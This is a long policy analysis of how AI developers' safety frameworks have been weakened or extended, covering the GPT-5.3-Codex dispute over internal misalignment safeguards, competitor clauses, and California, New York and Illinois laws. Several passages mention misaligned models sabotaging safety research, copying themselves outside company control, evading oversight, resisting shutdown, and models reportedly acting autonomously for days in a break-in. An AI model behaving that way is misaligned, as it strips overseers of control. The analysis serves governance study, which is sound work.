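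A loose promise can be more honest than a firm one that the developer won't keep. In an early version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI considers it warranted. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a sharply critical review, claims that OpenAI ignored the earlier promise and calls the new one "weaker but more honest".

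These are good reasons to leave some triggers open, but not to be vague about everything else. A developer that can't choose the right test today can still promise to name the test and the pass mark before running it, publish the result by a set date, and let someone else decide whether the model passed. OpenAI already sets performance levels in advance, so it could publish them in advance too. A clause could also have an expiry date, which would force the developer to replace an outdated threshold publicly.

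Some of the vague language has nothing to do with science. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It could promise to consult them without any new measurement technique.

### What the framework required for internal use

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned models that a company uses internally. A misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, could do harm even if no customer used it. For example, it might sabotage safety research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

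The Preparedness Framework covers this danger in a table row on models with High cybersecurity abilities, the level below Critical. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the neighbouring column, which explains the danger, it writes that a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could undermine its management of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

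It was unclear whether a High rating alone required the safeguards or the model also needed long-range autonomy. AI Lab Watch noticed this ambiguity when it reviewed the 2025 version. It wrote that High cyber abilities would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy.

### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

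OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. But in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

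Most of the safeguards in the system card were meant to stop customers from misusing the model. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but not in real time, so the monitoring could detect bad behaviour but not prevent it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards, though it thought the monitoring suggested that the model was unlikely to be misaligned.

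OpenAI said in a later note that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework "is ambiguous" and could give the impression that any model with a High cyber rating needed the internal safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and that it would make this more explicit in future versions.

OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust way to test for it and no set threshold. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well an AI carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

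### The accusation and the replies

Within days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI had given the model a High rating but did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own, and that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

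OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had been through the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests. The company's own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim that the text was unclear, writing that he had read the documents and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on any investigation, including whether one existed.

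### Which reading fits the text better

OpenAI's reading fits the clause's purpose. The safeguards exist to stop a model from carrying out harmful plans of its own, and a model that can't sustain a long plan is less likely to succeed at one. OpenAI also did not invent the ambiguity after the release, since AI Lab Watch, a critic of the company, had found it in the same sentence and noted it in a footnote.

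But the rest of the framework supports Calvin's reading. The requirement is unconditional, and autonomy is mentioned in an explanation of the danger. Long-range autonomy also has its own row in another table, where OpenAI's "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model has High abilities in any tracked area. If the cybersecurity requirement applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that row. It would still add a firm requirement where the row has only a potential response, but that seems a strange way to write the rule.

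The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. OpenAI could have made that argument, with evidence, in a safeguards report. It may have done something similar internally, since its Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model wasn't autonomous enough. But the system card summarises a safeguards report only for misuse.

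OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that ability. It could not confidently rule out long-range autonomy either, because it had no robust test for it, yet it proceeded as if the model lacked it. According to the system card, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This is some evidence of long-range autonomy, though it does not establish it as OpenAI defines it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have applied the safeguards.

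Calvin's reading seems better, but not clearly enough to be sure a court would adopt it. Even if a court did, there would still be a dispute over what counted as adequate protection. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and AI Lab Watch complained that this phrase could describe the right response at any level of danger.

Most of the critics' facts came from OpenAI itself. The system card disclosed the rating, the weakness of the internal monitoring, the lack of a robust autonomy test and the company's own doubts about its wording. Even with these disclosures, outsiders could not establish a breach because the wording was unclear. OpenAI could have settled the main question in advance by adding either "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" or "only if the model has long-range autonomy" to the clause. As with its late outside testing, OpenAI's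 openness exposed it to criticism, because a less open company would have given the Midas Project much less evidence.

None of this proves that OpenAI wrote the clause vaguely on purpose. Drafting mistakes are common in technical standards too, and this may have been one. But OpenAI benefited from the ambiguity because it was also the first to interpret the clause. When the company explained what it had meant, it narrowed the rule in practice without changing the framework's text, so Zhu's count of revisions would miss the change.

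### Whether anyone has settled it since

Apparently no court or regulator has ruled on the February accusation. The Hugging Face break-in revived it in July because the models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to satisfy even OpenAI's narrower reading of the clause. Johnston asked Nolan "where are the safeguards now", and OpenAI promised a technical report after its review. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

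California's attorney general responded to the break-in by announcing a formal investigation in August and serving OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, and the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. But the claims on the complaint's title page are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breaking SB 53. A court could therefore find against OpenAI without deciding what the disputed clause meant.

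OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed the clause either. It said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but its September announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 version, and it doesn't appear to have published a newer one since. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI now treats as its framework under California law, has no equivalent clause. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight, and its general test is again whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

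The newer framework has already led to a similar dispute. In September 2026, the Midas Project complained about unpublished risk assessments, specifically the risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini confirmed that the models' system cards did not mention the tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. It again said it was confident it had complied.

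The tiers are visibly missing from the system cards, but OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments. The Midas Project can't show from the cards that OpenAI never assigned the tiers internally, or that the promised details had to include them.

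## Whether a reduced version becomes the norm

When a developer leaves out part of a standard, the norm changes only if other developers follow, whether or not anyone can prove a breach. They might copy the omission, follow because they are losing customers to that company, or follow because the law requires no more than that company does. Copying is easiest to trace in the pledge to pause development, which developers have reworded several times.

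### Exceptions for what rivals do

METR's 2023 proposal contained an exception for a developer whose rivals were scaling dangerously, and so did Anthropic's first policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic later widened its exception. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, though it promised to press the US government for regulation. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took Anthropic's pledge to pause as unconditional.

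OpenAI put its competitor clause in the main text of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim to be more protective. OpenAI reasons that a rival's release could raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards help.

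Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), Google DeepMind's framework under the parent company's name, has no separate clause of this kind. Instead, Google considers rivals' behaviour when it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if comparable models are no better protected. Google doesn't promise to announce when it has relied on a rival's conduct, or to stay more protective than the rival. For models that could speed up AI research, its list of considerations includes rivals' security but not their release safeguards.

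The reasoning about added risk is sound for one company at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and that a rival's unprotected model raises that chance to 3 per cent. A second, similar model might raise it only to 3.2 per cent, because attackers already have what they need. But if five companies each released a model on this reasoning, they would together add one percentage point, half as much as the first model did, and each could honestly call its own share small.

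A leading developer is unlikely to copy a company like Cohere, but under a competitor clause, omissions by the laxest company with a comparable model can lower the standard for the others, even if that company has few customers. OpenAI's condition would require OpenAI to keep a higher standard than that company, while Google's wording would let Google match its security.

### Meta's new label for its highest risk level

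Meta (2025) labelled the highest risk level in its first framework "Stop development". A model reached that level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network, and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* changed that label to "Develop with Mitigations" and changed the label for the next level down from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

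The labels changed more than the rules did. In 2025 Meta could resume development once it had identified adequate safeguards. Now it may continue only after it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The threshold for the top level is also lower, since a model qualifies if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. But Meta's description of that level no longer mentions stopping or pausing, and its summary table lets development proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which leaves Meta to decide what is acceptable.

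Meta gave no reason for dropping the old label. Its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and doesn't mention the label or competitors.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made the clearest break with its earlier policy. Until February 2026, it had committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. But it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which the old policy would have required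 Anthropic to have for more dangerous models.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

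Anthropic's announcement (2026) adds practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but such uncertain evidence made a weak case. It also thought that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

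An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes two cases in which the company would still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields that matter to international security. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay its own until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it would delay until its own safeguards were as good. The contents page of version 3.4 (2026) shows that the appendix was still there in July.

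Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and lower them if rivals fell short, but now starts from looser ones and raises them if rivals do well or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which Anthropic expects to happen often.

| Framework | If rivals' safeguards are known to be weak | If nobody can tell |
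|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | May lower its own | Keeps the strict safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower its own, but must stay above the rival | Keeps its safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Follows its own plan unless it has a clear lead | Follows its own plan |
| Google, April 2026 | Counts this in favour of release | Relies on other considerations |

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to favor it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they believed that keeping the pledge to pause, with its exception, would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added. They preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still thought the change made the release of a dangerous model more likely, because breaking the pledge would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a report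 that admits the risk.

### Whether all four weakened their pledges

The Future of Life Institute found that all four companies had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause. Its reviewers saw a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks in general.

The texts support the institute's finding to different degrees. Anthropic dropped its pledge, though the pledge had included an exception from the start. OpenAI still promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the competitor clause could let it settle for weaker ones. Google makes adequate security a condition of developing its most dangerous models further, but its rules on accepting risk don't require it to stop if the security isn't ready. The institute asked Google to "reverse the backsliding". Meta's case is the most debatable, because the company softened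 the language while tightening some of the conditions.

### Copying or a common response to competition

Developers borrow from one another's frameworks. In the footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Meta required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (impossible without advanced AI), and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and added "measurable".

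OpenAI then stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people's beliefs, because it didn't fit the criteria. This is the best example of one developer's template helping another to narrow its framework. But OpenAI set its own very high threshold for severe harm (death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), so Meta wasn't responsible for the result.

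The competitor clause may have spread in the same way. OpenAI published its version six months after Anthropic widened its exception. The same OpenAI document cites Anthropic's updated policy, so OpenAI's staff had probably seen the footnote. But neither company says it copied this part, and METR had already proposed an exception that both could have drawn on.

Judging by the dates, a reduced version may be becoming the norm for pledges to pause. Anthropic dropped its pledge on 24 February 2026, Meta announced its new framework on 8 April, and Google published version 3.1 on 17 April. In between, Williams and Freund worried that others would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger TheZvi asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

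However, six weeks is a short time to decide on, write and approve a new framework, so Meta and Google may have started theirs earlier. The Future of Life Institute noted that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which would also explain the timing. OpenAI's clause predates Anthropic's change by ten months, so OpenAI can't have copied it.

A shared response to competition explains the pledges at least as well. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". It also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing,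 and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three statements of support depended on several well-resourced companies, including American and Chinese ones, stopping together on terms that others could verify.

So copying probably helped spread the form of the competitor clause, while shared pressure did more to weaken the pledges. If other developers were mainly copying Anthropic, Anthropic could restore the old norm by restoring its pledge. But if they all face the same pressure, restoring the pledge would put Anthropic back where it was in January 2026, and the others would have no new reason to follow.

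The company that invented the requirement, and whose framework still gets the highest marks, withdrew that requirement more openly than any other company. Both cases look different from that of exported templates in C++, where vendors skipped a requirement they had never wanted and the committee then removed it.

### Why a missing safeguard doesn't spread through customers

In computing, a vendor's choices often constrain other companies, because their products have to be compatible. Suppose buyers value a product that follows the full standard at 10 and a reduced version at 8, but each gains 1 for every tenth of the market that uses it, because files and add-ons made for one version work badly with the other. If 80 per cent of buyers have the reduced version, it is worth 16 and the full one only 12. Once the reduced version passes 60 per cent of the market, the remaining buyers are better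 off switching to it, even though they think it is the worse product. TCP/IP had a similar advantage over OSI, since a network is more useful when it connects to everyone else's.

AI safeguards have no such tipping point. If a bank buys a model from a careful developer, its software keeps working even when other banks buy from a developer that tests less, and the careful developer doesn't have to drop its own tests to stay compatible. A developer can also restore a safeguard it left out without losing compatibility, whereas a company that went back to OSI in 1995 would have had few networks to connect to.

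Customers sometimes notice when a safeguard is present. Anthropic screens users' questions and its models' answers to block help with biological weapons, and it has to exempt some trusted users, because a biologist with a legitimate question might otherwise be refused and try another company's model. This resembles P3P, where a site's cookies could be blocked if its privacy policy was honest but accepted if the policy was meaningless. Hardly any customer would encounter a pledge to pause, however, so the commercial pressure falls on the safeguards that customers do encounter, and all twelve frameworks promise those.

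"Prevailing" therefore has to mean something different for an AI developer than for a vendor. It could mean only that the developer left something out and kept its customers. That probably happens often, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to do the same.

A stronger meaning is that the company saves enough time or money to pull ahead, so more careful rivals must cut back to keep up. Anthropic expresses this fear when it writes about the weakest developers setting the pace. There is little sign of this so far. The companies with the most complete frameworks are still among the leaders, and OpenAI's partial two-week pause in training didn't stop it from releasing new models that autumn. A year-long pause might have a very different effect, but no leading developer has tried one.

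Openly released models come closest to having the effect that compatibility has in computing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take back the copies. Google says it may lower its recommended security for a model whose abilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. One release could therefore change the security Google considers adequate for its own comparable models, without any involvement from customers.

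### OpenAI's two documents

Law could turn a reduced version into the norm more directly, by making it the official version. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, to meet "baseline legal requirements", and kept the older Preparedness Framework alongside it. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

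| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
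| Halt to development | At the Critical level | No explicit halt |
| Competitor clause | Yes | No |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework can be read as a declared minimum profile, in which OpenAI has chosen the part of its safety practice that the law will hold it to and left the rest as voluntary policy. The treatment of cyberattacks supports this reading. The new framework describes its highest tier in almost the same words as the Critical level in the older Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that fits this description triggers a halt to development. The Frontier Governance Framework attaches no specific consequence to it beyond the general rule that the remaining risk must be acceptable. The new framework also lacks the requirement at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

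The other reading is that OpenAI has given the public a clearer binding minimum. The new framework covers much smaller disasters and more kinds of risk. Because it has no competitor clause, OpenAI can't cite a written exception if a rival behaves badly, although it might make a similar argument using the undefined word "acceptable". Separating the documents also protects the ambitious one. If every voluntary sentence could become evidence in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers would want to remove the strongest promises, and a single combined document might end up weaker than either of these two.

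Whether OpenAI keeps using its voluntary Preparedness Framework will help to decide between the readings. If it stopped, only the legal minimum would remain. So far OpenAI has kept using the framework, both for Astra and in the system cards that the Midas Project complained about in September. It is therefore doing more than the law requires, although a few months is a short trial.

Anthropic had already written a separate compliance framework, while Google kept a single document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, tentatively welcomed Google's choice and considered the separate documents at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary.

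Five days after publishing its new framework, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would follow the approach of recent state laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress passed such a law, the baseline that OpenAI's legal document is built to meet would become roughly the national one. Companies that promise more than the law requires might then see less reason to do so. But companies that have published nothing would have to do more, and developers couldn't revise the law as they can their own policies.

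The direction of influence has also differed from the C++ case, where the committee changed the standard to reflect what vendors had left out. Williams and Freund describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators adopted the practice of companies that had frameworks and began to require it of others.

### What developers have added

OpenAI published a safety framework within months of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and the total has since reached twelve. The Frontier Model Forum reports that all of its members have one. This is roughly what Anthropic meant by a "race to the top", and it is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which every company sinks to the level of the laxest. However, growth stalled in 2026, and the Seoul commitments probably did as much to spread frameworks as Anthropic's example, because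 they set a deadline.

Each recent revision has broadened Google DeepMind's framework. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It told Axios that it had developed new tests for this ability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In April 2026 it introduced two lower thresholds, which require it to assess and reduce risks that are significant but not yet severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The other covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out their significantly undermining human control.

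The same revision raised the recommended security for models that criminals or terrorists could misuse. Google now adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as dedicated insider-risk teams and identity checks on staff with sensitive access. Some of these measures are expensive and invisible to customers, so adding them counts against the prediction that developers only cut such measures. The GovAI review calls version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement", but criticises Google for not explaining the difference between significant and severe harm or identifying who can block a release. In the same document, Google counts rivals' weak safeguards in favour of releasing a model, so one revision can be stricter in some places and looser in others.

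Anthropic and Meta added reporting duties when they changed their pledges. Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The reports must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits of continuing justify the risks. For the most capable models, outside reviewers will publish their own comments. Williams and Freund knew of no other company that did this in a structured way.

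Meta promised a report with each major release, including any evidence that training had made a model's reasoning harder to interpret. It also plans to give the relevant authorities summaries of the risks from internal use. That could reflect Anthropic's influence, but California also requires reports on catastrophic risk, so Meta may only have been preparing to comply.

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to implement. This competitor clause could lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards when a rival does better. Its effect may be modest, because it excludes safeguards that would be more expensive for Anthropic than for the rival, and Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model while it catches up. But if several developers adopted the same clause, a cheap improvement at one company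 could spread to all of them.

As the adoption model would predict, most of these additions are reports, risk categories and procedures, while the pledges that developers weakened were about when to stop. The reports still have some value because critics can examine a company's published reasons for continuing, whereas the old pledge gave them little to examine until a model came near a threshold.

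Manipulation is an example of a subject that was dropped and later came back. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to the company's usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months later. In May 2026, OpenAI brought it back as one of the four risks in its Frontier Governance Framework.

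OpenAI seems to have borrowed some of Google's language on manipulation. In April 2026 Google called its work in this area "exploratory", "subject to further research", and liable to be "substantially changed over time". OpenAI used all three phrases the following month. But OpenAI put manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, so it more likely brought the topic back because of legal requirements than because of Google's example.

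Google defines a threshold for manipulation and recommends a level of security for models that reach it. OpenAI has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so no test result on manipulation would put an OpenAI model in a higher tier. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since a campaign to sway an election is easier to spot in real use than in a laboratory.

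## Declarations, audits and laws that could expose an omission

If companies had to list the parts of a standard they left out, outsiders would not have to find the gaps themselves. Standards bodies in computing have used such lists for decades, and AI law is moving in a similar direction. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. These laws make omissions easier to see, but they also give companies a new reason to promise less.

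### Listing what a product supports

Under ISO/IEC 9646, the standard for testing OSI products, the committee that writes a networking standard also writes a blank conformance statement, which is a questionnaire with a row for each feature. Each row cites the clause that defines the feature and marks it as mandatory, optional, or mandatory only under a stated condition. The supplier enters whether its product supports the feature. If the supplier enters "no" beside a mandatory feature, a test laboratory knows before running any tests that the product doesn't conform. The laboratory uses the "yes" answers to choose what to test.

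A supplier can leave an awkward gap out of its brochure, but on the questionnaire it must either admit the gap or give a false answer that a test might expose.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires a similar document called a statement of applicability. The standard lists 38 controls, such as assessing how an AI system affects people. The organisation must state which controls it needs and justify including or leaving out each one. An auditor checks the statement before issuing a certificate, but the organisation doesn't have to publish the statement. Like ISO 14001, the standard covers how an organisation manages a problem but sets no maximum level of risk.

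According to Microsoft's *Difficult decisions between loose conformance and true interoperability*, a draft of Office Open XML, the file format behind modern Word and Excel documents, let companies implement as much or as little of the format as they liked. If they claimed to conform to one part, they had to implement all of it or state what they had left out. The committee didn't want to force a program that reads documents aloud, for example, to support page layout. The post quotes Rick Jelliffe, who worried about loose conformance but saw the value of declaring gaps. He argued that buyers can accept a product's failures if they know it has only partial support, but will be angry if they were promised full support.

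Under the draft rule, a program that did almost nothing could conform as long as its maker declared how little it did. The declaration would warn buyers, but it wouldn't improve the program. Buyers would also have to trust the declaration, because the draft had no test suite. P3P's privacy policies were declarations too, and Leon and colleagues found errors in a third of those they examined.

### A form for one of Amazon's promises

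Amazon's framework sets thresholds for three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and automated AI research. METR quotes Amazon's promise that when evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". The table shows how a hypothetical conformance form could divide this promise into items.

| Item | Status | What Amazon would enter | What the answer could expose |
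|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for each of the three dangers | Needed before the promise can apply | Names and dates of the tests | A skipped or late test |
| Decide whether the model crossed a threshold | Needed before the promise can apply | Crossed, not crossed or unclear | A doubtful result that Amazon treated as a pass |
| Apply safeguards | Mandatory if crossed | Each safeguard and its starting date | A missing or late safeguard |
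| Make the safeguards "appropriate" | Mandatory if crossed | Amazon's reasons | Little, because the promise doesn't define the word |

The first three rows would make Amazon's conduct much easier to see, which would raise q in the adoption model. The last row would let readers judge Amazon's reasons, but it would raise s, the chance that the wording settles whether there was a breach, only a little.

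A form can also expose bad drafting before anyone relies on the rules, because whoever writes the form has to state in the status column when each rule applies. With such a form, OpenAI would have had to choose between "mandatory" and "mandatory if the model has long-range autonomy" before the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began.

Filling in the form would take much less work than running the tests. Some answers, such as the details of a security system, could help attackers, so a developer might reasonably show those only to an auditor.

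### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

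Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public doesn't see these summaries. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the unredacted originals for five years.

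SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A similar ban might have helped with P3P, where websites published meaningless codes and the Federal Trade Commission had brought no case over them by 2010. But SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. A company accused of breaking an ambiguous promise could therefore legally say it had complied, as long as its reading of the promise was reasonable.

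Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework also commits a violation. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation.

A $1 million fine is very small for these companies. In the adoption model's worked example, safeguards on internal use cost $25 million more than they brought in. Even with tight wording and an 80 per cent chance that outsiders would see the omission, the fine adds only $720,000 to the expected loss from skipping them. The state would have to prove about 35 violations to make skipping the safeguards unprofitable through fines alone. A developer found to have broken the law might lose far more from customers leaving or regulation tightening, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee either.

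The attorney general also has to learn about an omission before suing. SB 53 protects employees who report violations if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and California's general whistleblower law protects other staff. But nobody outside a company routinely checks whether it follows its framework. The law firm Akerman wrote in 2026 that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for such checks.

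### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of California's law, including most of its definitions and the same ten topics.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a published framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
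| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York official could therefore object to a single vague sentence about capability thresholds more easily than a Californian one. The New York law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting and publication requirements without a new law.

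New York weakened its law in other respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill as first introduced had also required third-party auditors. A bill introduced in May 2026 would add third-party checks, but Smith Moses's (2026) tracking page lists that bill as still in committee.

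Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain each deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year.

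The auditor would see much more than the public. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text as it left the first chamber), would give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer could restrict copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

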